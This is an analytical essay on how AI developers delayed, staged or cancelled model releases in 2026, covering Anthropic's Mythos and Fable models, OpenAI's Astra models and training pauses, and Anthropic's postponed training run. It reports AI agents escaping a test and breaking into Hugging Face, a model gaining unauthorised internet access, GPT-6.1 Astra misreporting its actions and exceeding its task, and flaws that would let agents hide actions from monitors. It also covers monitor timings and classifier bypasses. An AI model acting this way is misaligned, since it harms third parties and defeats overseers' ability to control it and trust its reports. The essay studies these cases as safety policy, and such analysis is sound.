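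The expansion on 2 June fits neither account well. The new partners received the model without the public safeguards, and Anthropic announced no new capacity for them. The company had spent several weeks in talks with the government, which had opposed a smaller expansion in April. The government's consent may have mattered more at that point than computing capacity or safeguards.

By 9 June, the classifiers were ready and Anthropic had been buying large amounts of computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company's prospectus, which lists an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon from May 2026 onwards and several deals with SpaceXAI signed between May and October. The price of the restricted model had also fallen by 60%, from $25 to $10 per million tokens of input and from $125 to $50 per million of output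 (a token is a short piece of text). A drop of that size suggests that the new model may have been cheaper to run, although prices don't always follow costs. However, Anthropic did not expect all of the SpaceXAI capacity until December, so it released Fable 5 without waiting for most of its new computers.

Two comparisons are more informative than the dates about why access was limited. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so their answers should take about as much computing, apart from the classifiers. Yet anyone can buy Fable, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in September. Fear of misuse can explain that difference, but a shortage of chips cannot. Customers who pay by use and those on flat-fee plans got the same model behind the same classifiers, so the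 reason one group had to wait could be a shortage of chips but not safety.

Neither comparison settles what Anthropic was thinking in April, when no version with the new classifiers existed and nobody outside the company knew how many customers it could have served. Two reasons for delay eased during the same nine weeks, and public records cannot show whether either would have been enough by itself, though internal demand forecasts from March might. But a company that is only short of chips can charge a high price and limit each customer's use, as Anthropic did in June, without turning the public away, which counts against capacity as the whole explanation. Most likely, the danger was reason enough to restrict the model, and the shortage made it cheaper to do so.

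### How a shortage affects the decision

A company that lacks the computing capacity to serve the public loses little by delaying a release, so d, the share of a release's value that survives a delay, stays close to 1 in the earlier calculation. The shortage gives the company a reason to be cautious, and the extra weeks are useful if it spends them on safeguards.

Once the new computing capacity arrives, the pressure reverses and favours release. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the SpaceXAI arrangements will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $100 million a day, after all the capacity is in place. The developer needs paying customers to cover that expense, and holding a finished model for a safety review begins to look wasteful. A developer may therefore find it easy to be patient before its data centres open and much harder afterwards, even though the model is no safer.

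A shortage also determines which customers come first. At Fable 5's prices, a programming job that uses a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output brings in $20 from a customer who pays by use, but no extra revenue from one on a flat-fee plan. When the two compete for the same chips, the company has an obvious reason to serve the customer who pays by use. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes this order, with usage-based business plans ahead of ordinary subscriptions. Serving the highest payers first is not a safety measure, because it doesn't screen out customers who would use the model carelessly.

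Safety work, such as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's new monitoring, uses chips without bringing in revenue. Outside testers have the least claim on computing capacity. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had days with a model, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection with a cap on how much each could use, and they reached the cap before they could finish a thorough test.

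Such a cap weakens the argument that automation can make up for a short schedule. Suppose a team wants to run each of 200 tasks 300 times, which gives a 95% chance, on each task, of seeing a misbehaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs. That takes 60,000 runs. If the connection allows 5,000 runs a day and the team has five days, it can run each task only 125 times, and the chance falls to about 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a lack of computing power can reduce a tester's evidence as much as a lack of time.

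More computing power would not solve all the problems testers described to Axios. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and he expected to bid against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed much of the trouble to companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. That makes it hard for testers to insist on a larger share of the chips. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic promised earlier access and a significant amount of computing power to government testers, which addresses the problem for only that group of outside testers.

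The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a useful comparison because nobody attributed its delay to safety. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had missed a planned May launch for its R2 model after failing to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use them instead of chips from the American company Nvidia. Huawei sent engineers to help, without success, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while it tried to get Huawei's chips to run the finished model. The newspaper also mentioned slow data labelling, so hardware was the main cause but may not have been the only one.

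A delay of that kind does not by itself improve safety. In the numerical example, waiting was worth 80d because the extra work cut the chance of harm from 3% to 1%. If the developer waits only for chips, the chance stays at 3% and the later release is worth 40d, which is never more than the value of releasing at once. DeepSeek could not choose between releasing and waiting because it did not yet have a model to release. Anthropic did have a model, and the value of its nine weeks depended on the classifiers and patches that people produced in that time.

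### Learning from a small release

The best-known early case of staged deployment is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the smallest version at once and larger ones in May and August. Also in August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which left OpenAI with less to gain by waiting. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A shortage of chips cannot explain the delay, because OpenAI gave away the files for others to run on their own machines.

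Google also began with restricted access when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Outsiders can now infer little about a developer's reasons from a restricted start, because restricting access both saves computing capacity and limits misuse.

The argument for starting small is that a developer can learn from real use while a mistake would still do limited damage. With Mythos, the first users could also repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Willison, who was not among the chosen partners, accepted the restriction on those grounds, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* he called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Anthropic also learned, as it could hardly have done in a laboratory, that the world would run out of capacity to patch software long before it ran out of flaws to fix.

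The first users are usually friendly and don't test safeguards as an attacker would. The Glasswing partners had a version without the public safeguards, so their months of work could not test whether Fable 5's classifiers would withstand attacks. Within three days of the public launch, the government had received a report of a bypass. Access also leaked during the restricted phase. According to Lowenkron and Anderson, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Such leaks are the weak point of restricted release in the earlier example.

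Critics of staged release also worry that starting the process commits a developer to finishing it. Customers plan for the wider release, staff build towards it, and the company gradually stops asking whether to release the model and asks only when. Anthropic's language moved in that direction. In April it called general access to such models an "eventual goal", and by 2 June it said it was working on it as quickly as it could.

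The numerical example shows how such a commitment could remove the value of staging, which depends on the developer being prepared to stop halfway. The restricted phase was worth 26 units. Suppose it reveals that the chance of harm from a wide release is 5% and that further work will not reduce it. The wide release would then bring 70 units of benefit against an expected loss of 100. A developer that stops after the restricted phase keeps its 26 units, while one that goes ahead, with d at 0.95, ends up with −2.5.

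The Mythos case partly addresses this worry, because Anthropic never moved the unblocked version to full release. By October it had set up three levels of access for security professionals, each with its own conditions, and the public still had only the blocked version. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded the files. Anthropic later halted wide releases, which is further evidence that a developer can stop. But stopping becomes more disruptive with each stage. In April, Anthropic could have withdrawn Mythos by telling about 50 organisations, but in June the same step cut off every Fable 5 customer in the world.

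## OpenAI's Astra models, one released after delays and one cancelled

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI stopped part of its model training. Its next flagship model, Astra, was not involved in the breach, but soon proved better at hacking than any model the company had released. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a delay and cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

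### From the first warning to the release

Right after the breach, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, including some of the training for Astra. This pause began before OpenAI disclosed its length on 18 August. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the breach had forced the company to pause training.

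A second reason for caution emerged a week later, on 7 August, when OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Staff had reached their conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

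OpenAI acted on the possibility before it had proof. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and set automated monitors to watch the model wherever it worked as an agent. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Outsiders cannot measure the delay because OpenAI had never announced a launch date. It still declined to give one on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

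On 18 August, OpenAI said its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause delayed later models more than the coming release. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August under new security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company formally designated Astra as its first Critical model and declared the safeguards good enough for release. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

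### What the extra weeks produced

During the delay, OpenAI spent part of August testing Astra further, and the results made the model look more dangerous. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. Staff therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, which runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

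The company then had to show that its safeguards could control such a model. It considered both that a malicious user might direct Astra to attack someone and that Astra might exceed its authority with no malicious user involved.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try repeatedly. If ten different disguises for a forbidden request each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a request that gets past the model still has to get past separate classifiers and account monitoring. The refusal rate measures only the model's own part of the protection, which a determined attacker could probably defeat.

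OpenAI tested whether Astra would exceed its authority by placing decoy targets around the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach. A model could attack the decoys instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. On launch day, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave 48% for Sol on a test that it described in similar terms, and again zero for Astra. Both figures for Sol are far from zero, so the difference between them matters less than the size of the test. No attempts in 100 runs, for instance, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which is high for a model that will perform millions of tasks.

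It is also unclear how much a clean score on this test can predict. OpenAI had designed the decoys around one past incident and had trained Astra hard to respect security restrictions. On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out a range of unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Astra had evidently learned to avoid the behaviour seen in July without becoming safe in every similar situation.

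OpenAI also limited access, at first letting only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. More defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and was due to reach all paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. Such a short first stage leaves little time to learn from real use. For the general public, OpenAI relied more on refusals and monitors than on staged deployment. It accepted that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, much as Anthropic had with Fable 5's classifiers.

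### Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold until it had worked out further safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security standard, and it moved safety research into the secured environments first. This was a reasonable way to keep the commitment, since engineers cannot test safeguards on a model that nobody is allowed to run.

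A stricter reader could object that OpenAI took less than four weeks to write the new standard and decide it had met it, all while rewriting the framework. The company also made the Critical designation only once it was ready to say that the safeguards were sufficient. Because the framework lets OpenAI judge what is sufficient, outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed the standard to suit the model.

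Two of the three effects of a deadline appear not to have occurred here. OpenAI gathered more evidence than it had in early August, and its visible security rules became stricter. The third effect, a favourable reading of the evidence, remains possible, particularly for the decoy test, but OpenAI had no public date to meet. With GPT-4o, its leaders had chosen the date first and the testers had fitted their work into a week.

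Some of the pressure in August favoured delay. Skilled safety researchers are scarce, and several senior ones had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the short schedule for o3 the year before. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left without a pause. If so, not pausing could also have weakened OpenAI's competitive position, since those researchers might have joined a rival.

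### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. It expected the model to handle longer and more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, a day before its developer conference in San Francisco, the company said it would not release the model.

GPT-6.1 Astra had scored worse than its predecessor on deception and on staying within the task it was given. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could carry on without asking the user's permission and could use outside tools or services even when that was unsafe.

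These faults are worse together. A user can correct an agent that exceeds its instructions if it admits doing so, but if it misreports its actions, the user may not find out until the damage has spread, and anyone reviewing its work will be checking a false account.

Progress on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency of earlier models to give up before finishing a task, may have contributed to the decline. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at pushing through obstacles, but a model trained to be persistent may also try to get around a permission prompt or a blocked website. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had not yet established what caused the decline.

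Jain's two phrases describe different ways of deciding, because a safety bar doesn't allow trade-offs. OpenAI seems to have weighed the two qualities against each other when training the model and applied a bar when deciding whether to release it. None of the press accounts gives the passing score or the model's score, so "didn't quite" is the only indication of how close the decision was.

News outlets also disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model. The Associated Press called it a delay in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), while others wrote that OpenAI had cancelled or scrapped it. The company dropped this version and its October launch, but kept the underlying model and planned to train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI could therefore still benefit from much of its spending on training.

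### What OpenAI gave up by waiting

OpenAI was well placed to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, and that the company had released the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. With releases that frequent, the wait for another one was probably weeks or months.

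A recent flagship also reduces the benefit of the next release, because customers can already use most of what the company can offer. In the earlier example, a release worth 100 units could justify at most a 5% chance of a harm that costs 2,000. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have added only 10 units to what customers already got from GPT-6 Astra. Releasing it would then justify at most a 0.5% chance of that harm, even if OpenAI could never release the model later. If it added 50 units, the limit would be 2.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same risk could be acceptable in a company's first strong model and unacceptable in an upgrade a month later.

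Soon after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a partial substitute. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the model nearly matches the older GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. Customers who wanted a model that could work longer without supervision still had to wait. But OpenAI had something new to sell, and its leaders presumably knew about it when they gave up the October launch, since such a model takes more than a few days to prepare.

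Cancelling the release still meant that OpenAI lost the chance to present its best model at its annual conference. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement, and Jackson found OpenAI users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The conference date was fixed, but the October launch date was a soft one that OpenAI had chosen, and few people outside the company had been relying on it.

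OpenAI probably lost fairly little by waiting, because it had a recent flagship and a cheaper model. The type of fault also made the decision easier. ChatGPT and Codex users would have been among the first to suffer from an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, and they could have switched to a competitor. OpenAI would therefore have borne more of this harm than it would if a criminal used GPT-6 Astra to attack a hospital. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a defective product, but weaker evidence of what it would do if the danger fell entirely on third parties, a rival had just taken the lead and its own best model was a year old.

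### The September pause and the cost of stopping

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it had also stopped training its most capable models again. On 20 September, a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that training was still paused.

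| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| RL on models meant for release | July, after the breach | two weeks later |
| Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | task by task |
| Largest planned RL run | before 18 August | 28 August |
| RL training and internal use of frontier models | 20 September | 1 October |

The overlap may help explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra instead of postponing it by a few weeks. Any repair would have required more reinforcement learning, which the company could not do on 28 September. This is an inference from the dates, and the faults may have taken longer to repair anyway.

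OpenAI spent the eleven days looking for other ways out of its research environment. It had teams of AI agents try to escape, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that these weaknesses let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other programs use. OpenAI said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors.

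The pause led to repairs that OpenAI needed, but an eleven-day search could not rule out other flaws. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed weaknesses from a separate review earlier in the year. One would have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

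The cost of these pauses is hard to estimate. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, complained in November of a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported, but they gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of its size. Brockman gave a better indication of the effort at a New York Times conference, where he said that OpenAI had temporarily moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work after the breach, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето*.

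The two general pauses in training lasted a total of 25 days, a little over a quarter of a three-month lead. The actual loss was smaller because OpenAI continued its other research and its work on products. In the long run, monitoring could slow OpenAI down more. OpenAI specified that the overhead of roughly 20% applies to the inference computing it monitors (running a model, as opposed to updating it). If inference takes up 60% of an RL run, monitoring adds 12% to the computing the run needs, and a fixed number of chips completes about 11% less work. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing 39 days.

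To monitor the model, OpenAI uses small detectors that inspect its internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious sign. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were expected to stop the work. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour, long enough to do real damage. By late September, according to Asianet Newsable, new software was meant to flag odd behaviour within 15 minutes. Before July, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, so part of this expense was for protection it had previously gone without.

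### If a rival releases first

The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to loosen its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, expect no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI does not appear to have used this clause for either Astra model. It announced no such adjustment in its August and September posts, and using the clause in secret would have broken one of its conditions. OpenAI justified the release of GPT-6 Astra by pointing to new safeguards and did not mention a rival's conduct. It is also not obvious that any rival had triggered the clause, since Anthropic sold its most comparable model to the public with classifiers that blocked cybersecurity requests.

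The reasoning behind the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 4% chance of a catastrophic attack, and OpenAI's model would create a 1% chance with its present safeguards or 2% with weaker ones. If everyone who would misuse OpenAI's model would otherwise use the rival's, the overall risk is 4% with either set of safeguards. If the two risks are independent, weaker safeguards raise the total from about 5.0% to 5.9%. Whether the condition about overall risk is met therefore depends on how much the two groups of attackers overlap, which is very hard to measure.

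The reasoning fails for harm that a model causes by exceeding its authority. If a rival's agents are breaking into other companies' systems, OpenAI's agents are no less likely to do the same, so the two risks add up. OpenAI treated unauthorised action as one of the two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A rival's careless launch might justify somewhat looser refusals, but could hardly justify releasing a model with the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra.

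The clause can also do harm even if nobody invokes it, because staff who know that the requirements can be loosened may argue less forcefully for them. But a company with no legal way to loosen a rule might do so without telling anyone outside. The duty to announce an adjustment is therefore the most useful part of the clause.

### Who should make the decision

Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The company gave up a launch just before its conference, after pausing training over similar concerns. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson thinks this unlikely, because many people in AI sincerely fear what they are building and because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had also welcomed the August pause. She thinks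 pacing has no fixed length and that a laboratory should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, either by choice or because someone forces it to.

Jackson nonetheless argues that no private company should make this decision alone. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and it seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had reached government medical data. It also profits from having the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI continues to act sensibly, its competitors may not, and he expects trailing companies to be the most tempted to ignore safety concerns. He wants a regulatory framework under which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

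The cancelled model is an odd example for this argument, because a company needs nobody's permission to keep a product off the market. An outside authority matters when a company wants to release a model that others think it should hold back. GPT-6 Astra is a better example. OpenAI defined the threshold, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and chose the release date, and no outside body could have made it wait for the British institute's findings.

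In the summer, the US government was still developing a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, and companies did not know how long a review would take. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that government frameworks have a necessary role in setting broad standards. That reply leaves open who should judge a particular model.

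Giving a government the final say has its own risks, as the June order against Fable 5 showed. A review body would need expert staff, access to the model, published reasons and an appeals process. Without these, it might replace one unexplained judgment with another. A smaller step would be to use outside evaluators who can verify a company's claims but cannot block a launch. They could have checked the repairs that METR and Redwood had to take on trust.

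Shared standards would deal more directly with the fear of losing ground. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that laboratories and countries should start building tools to coordinate such pauses. Altman and Brockman went further in their November essay, proposing that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, so that cautious laboratories would not be at a disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The proposal serves OpenAI's interest in having its rivals bear the same burdens, but that does not make it wrong. Without some common rule, Freedman told Axios, the length and rigour of such efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour. The leading companies had continued to release advanced models despite their calls to slow down, according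 to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Outsiders could compare perplexity across companies more easily than judgments that safeguards are sufficient. But perplexity alone could not decide a release. OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6.1 Astra on the same underlying model and correct its behaviour through further reinforcement learning, so the deceptive version and a repaired one could have nearly the same perplexity.

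## Anthropic's postponed training run

OpenAI paused its training in 2026 after its models escaped from tests. Anthropic postponed a training run that autumn, but when Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, he wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a written promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, because it thought a developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe. Whether the two decisions are consistent depends mostly on how much a developer loses by delaying briefly.

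### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, pledging not to release a model above a given level of danger until it had matching safeguards. The policy was the first of its kind, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and other leading developers soon wrote their own. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that Amodei hoped the pledge would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation.

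The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-2 model may give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and not in more detail than a web search would. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might be able to give that kind of help. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on a Bloomberg article, reported that he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic launched it slightly late.

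Amodei called that decision painful, but the delay lasted only a few days. Three months later, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully meeting a commitment in its original 2023 policy. It had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had published general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. A standard set in advance offers less protection if the company can revise it before reaching it.

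The larger revision, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic now relies more on published risk reports and a safety roadmap. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as open to revision. A duty to pause that depends on the developer's lead takes into account what the developer would lose by waiting, so it is no longer a true safety standard.

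### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The developer that stopped also loses influence and can no longer study the most capable models.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the November delay, used rough numbers to show how a long pause could make the overall outcome slightly worse even if it made Anthropic's model much safer. In his example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops very powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if anyone else develops it first. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If a long pause raises Anthropic's own figure to 90% but cuts its chance of being first to 30%, the overall chance falls to 69%.

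A short delay that lowers Anthropic's chance of being first only from 50% to 45% is worthwhile if it raises the company's own figure from 80% to a little over 82%. A company can therefore reject a long pause and accept a six-week delay without contradicting itself.

Critics reply that every developer can make the same calculation with itself as the careful company. If OpenAI's leaders believe theirs is the careful one, they also get 70% without a long pause and 69% with one, so neither company pauses. Both could pause together without changing which is likely to be first. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 commentary on an earlier Amodei essay, Zvi complained that Amodei had in effect affirmed his commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

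This reply doesn't refute the argument, because one developer may be more careful than the rest. But every developer can make the same argument, so outsiders need evidence about how each company behaves to identify the careful one. The calculation also omits how Anthropic's own speed affects its rivals. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead accelerates the field.

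He thinks a benefit outweighs this cost. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic can improve its rivals' habits from second place, it has less reason to stay in the lead, and that staying there also draws everyone into the race for capability.

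The condition about a significant lead may also rarely be met. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to work on alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by then. Under the February policy, a company with so short a lead would not have to stop.

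### From September's essay to November's decision

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of further AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which made him worry that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

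He also explained why he had rejected earlier calls for a pause. He thought researchers in 2023 would have had little use for the extra time, because the models of the day couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks in any significant way. Researchers could learn a great deal about both from current models. He wrote that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is between about a ninth and a seventeenth of that time.

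His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

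In the November essay, Amodei announced measures that Anthropic had taken without waiting for the other two steps. The company had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment than it then had, so it postponed the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest.

The security concern was theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. This risk begins when training starts to produce something worth stealing, long before a release decision, so security improvements are most useful if they are in place before then. The case for doing alignment work before training is less clear, since developers can also correct a model's behaviour after pretraining.

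Anthropic separately stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, according to the essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The hold on releases ends when the classifiers are good enough, so the January date does not apply to it.

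Anthropic also reassigned staff to safety and security. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving over 100 more, including some senior team leaders. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun replacing other companies' software with its own. The staff transfers are harder to reverse than a change of date, and skilled engineers who spend the winter on security are not improving the next model, whether or not pretraining begins on time.

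### What carried on

Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. In a note to the essay, Amodei wrote that this would recover some of the lost time but by no means most, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Researchers can test new training methods on small models and use the best ones in January, so the delayed run may produce a better model than the November run would have.

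The company also kept selling new products that autumn. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with Mythos still limited to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn told CNBC (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

The cost of the postponement depends heavily on whether the computers reserved for the run stood idle, which is not publicly known. As a hypothetical example, if the run would have occupied chips that cost $20 million a day, leaving them idle for six weeks would waste $840 million. If other useful work filled 90% of that time, the waste would be $84 million. Anthropic had plenty of other work for its chips. It had been rationing Fable among flat-fee subscribers for lack of capacity, and reinforcement learning, safety tests and small experiments all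 need computing power.

The commenter Archimedes suggested under StanislavKrym's post that the delay might be part of a normal cycle. Anthropic could have just finished pretraining some new models and would now be using its time and chips for their later training anyway, in which case it gave up little by postponing the run. Unnamed people familiar with internal debates have said that both Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell, which fits this suggestion without confirming it.

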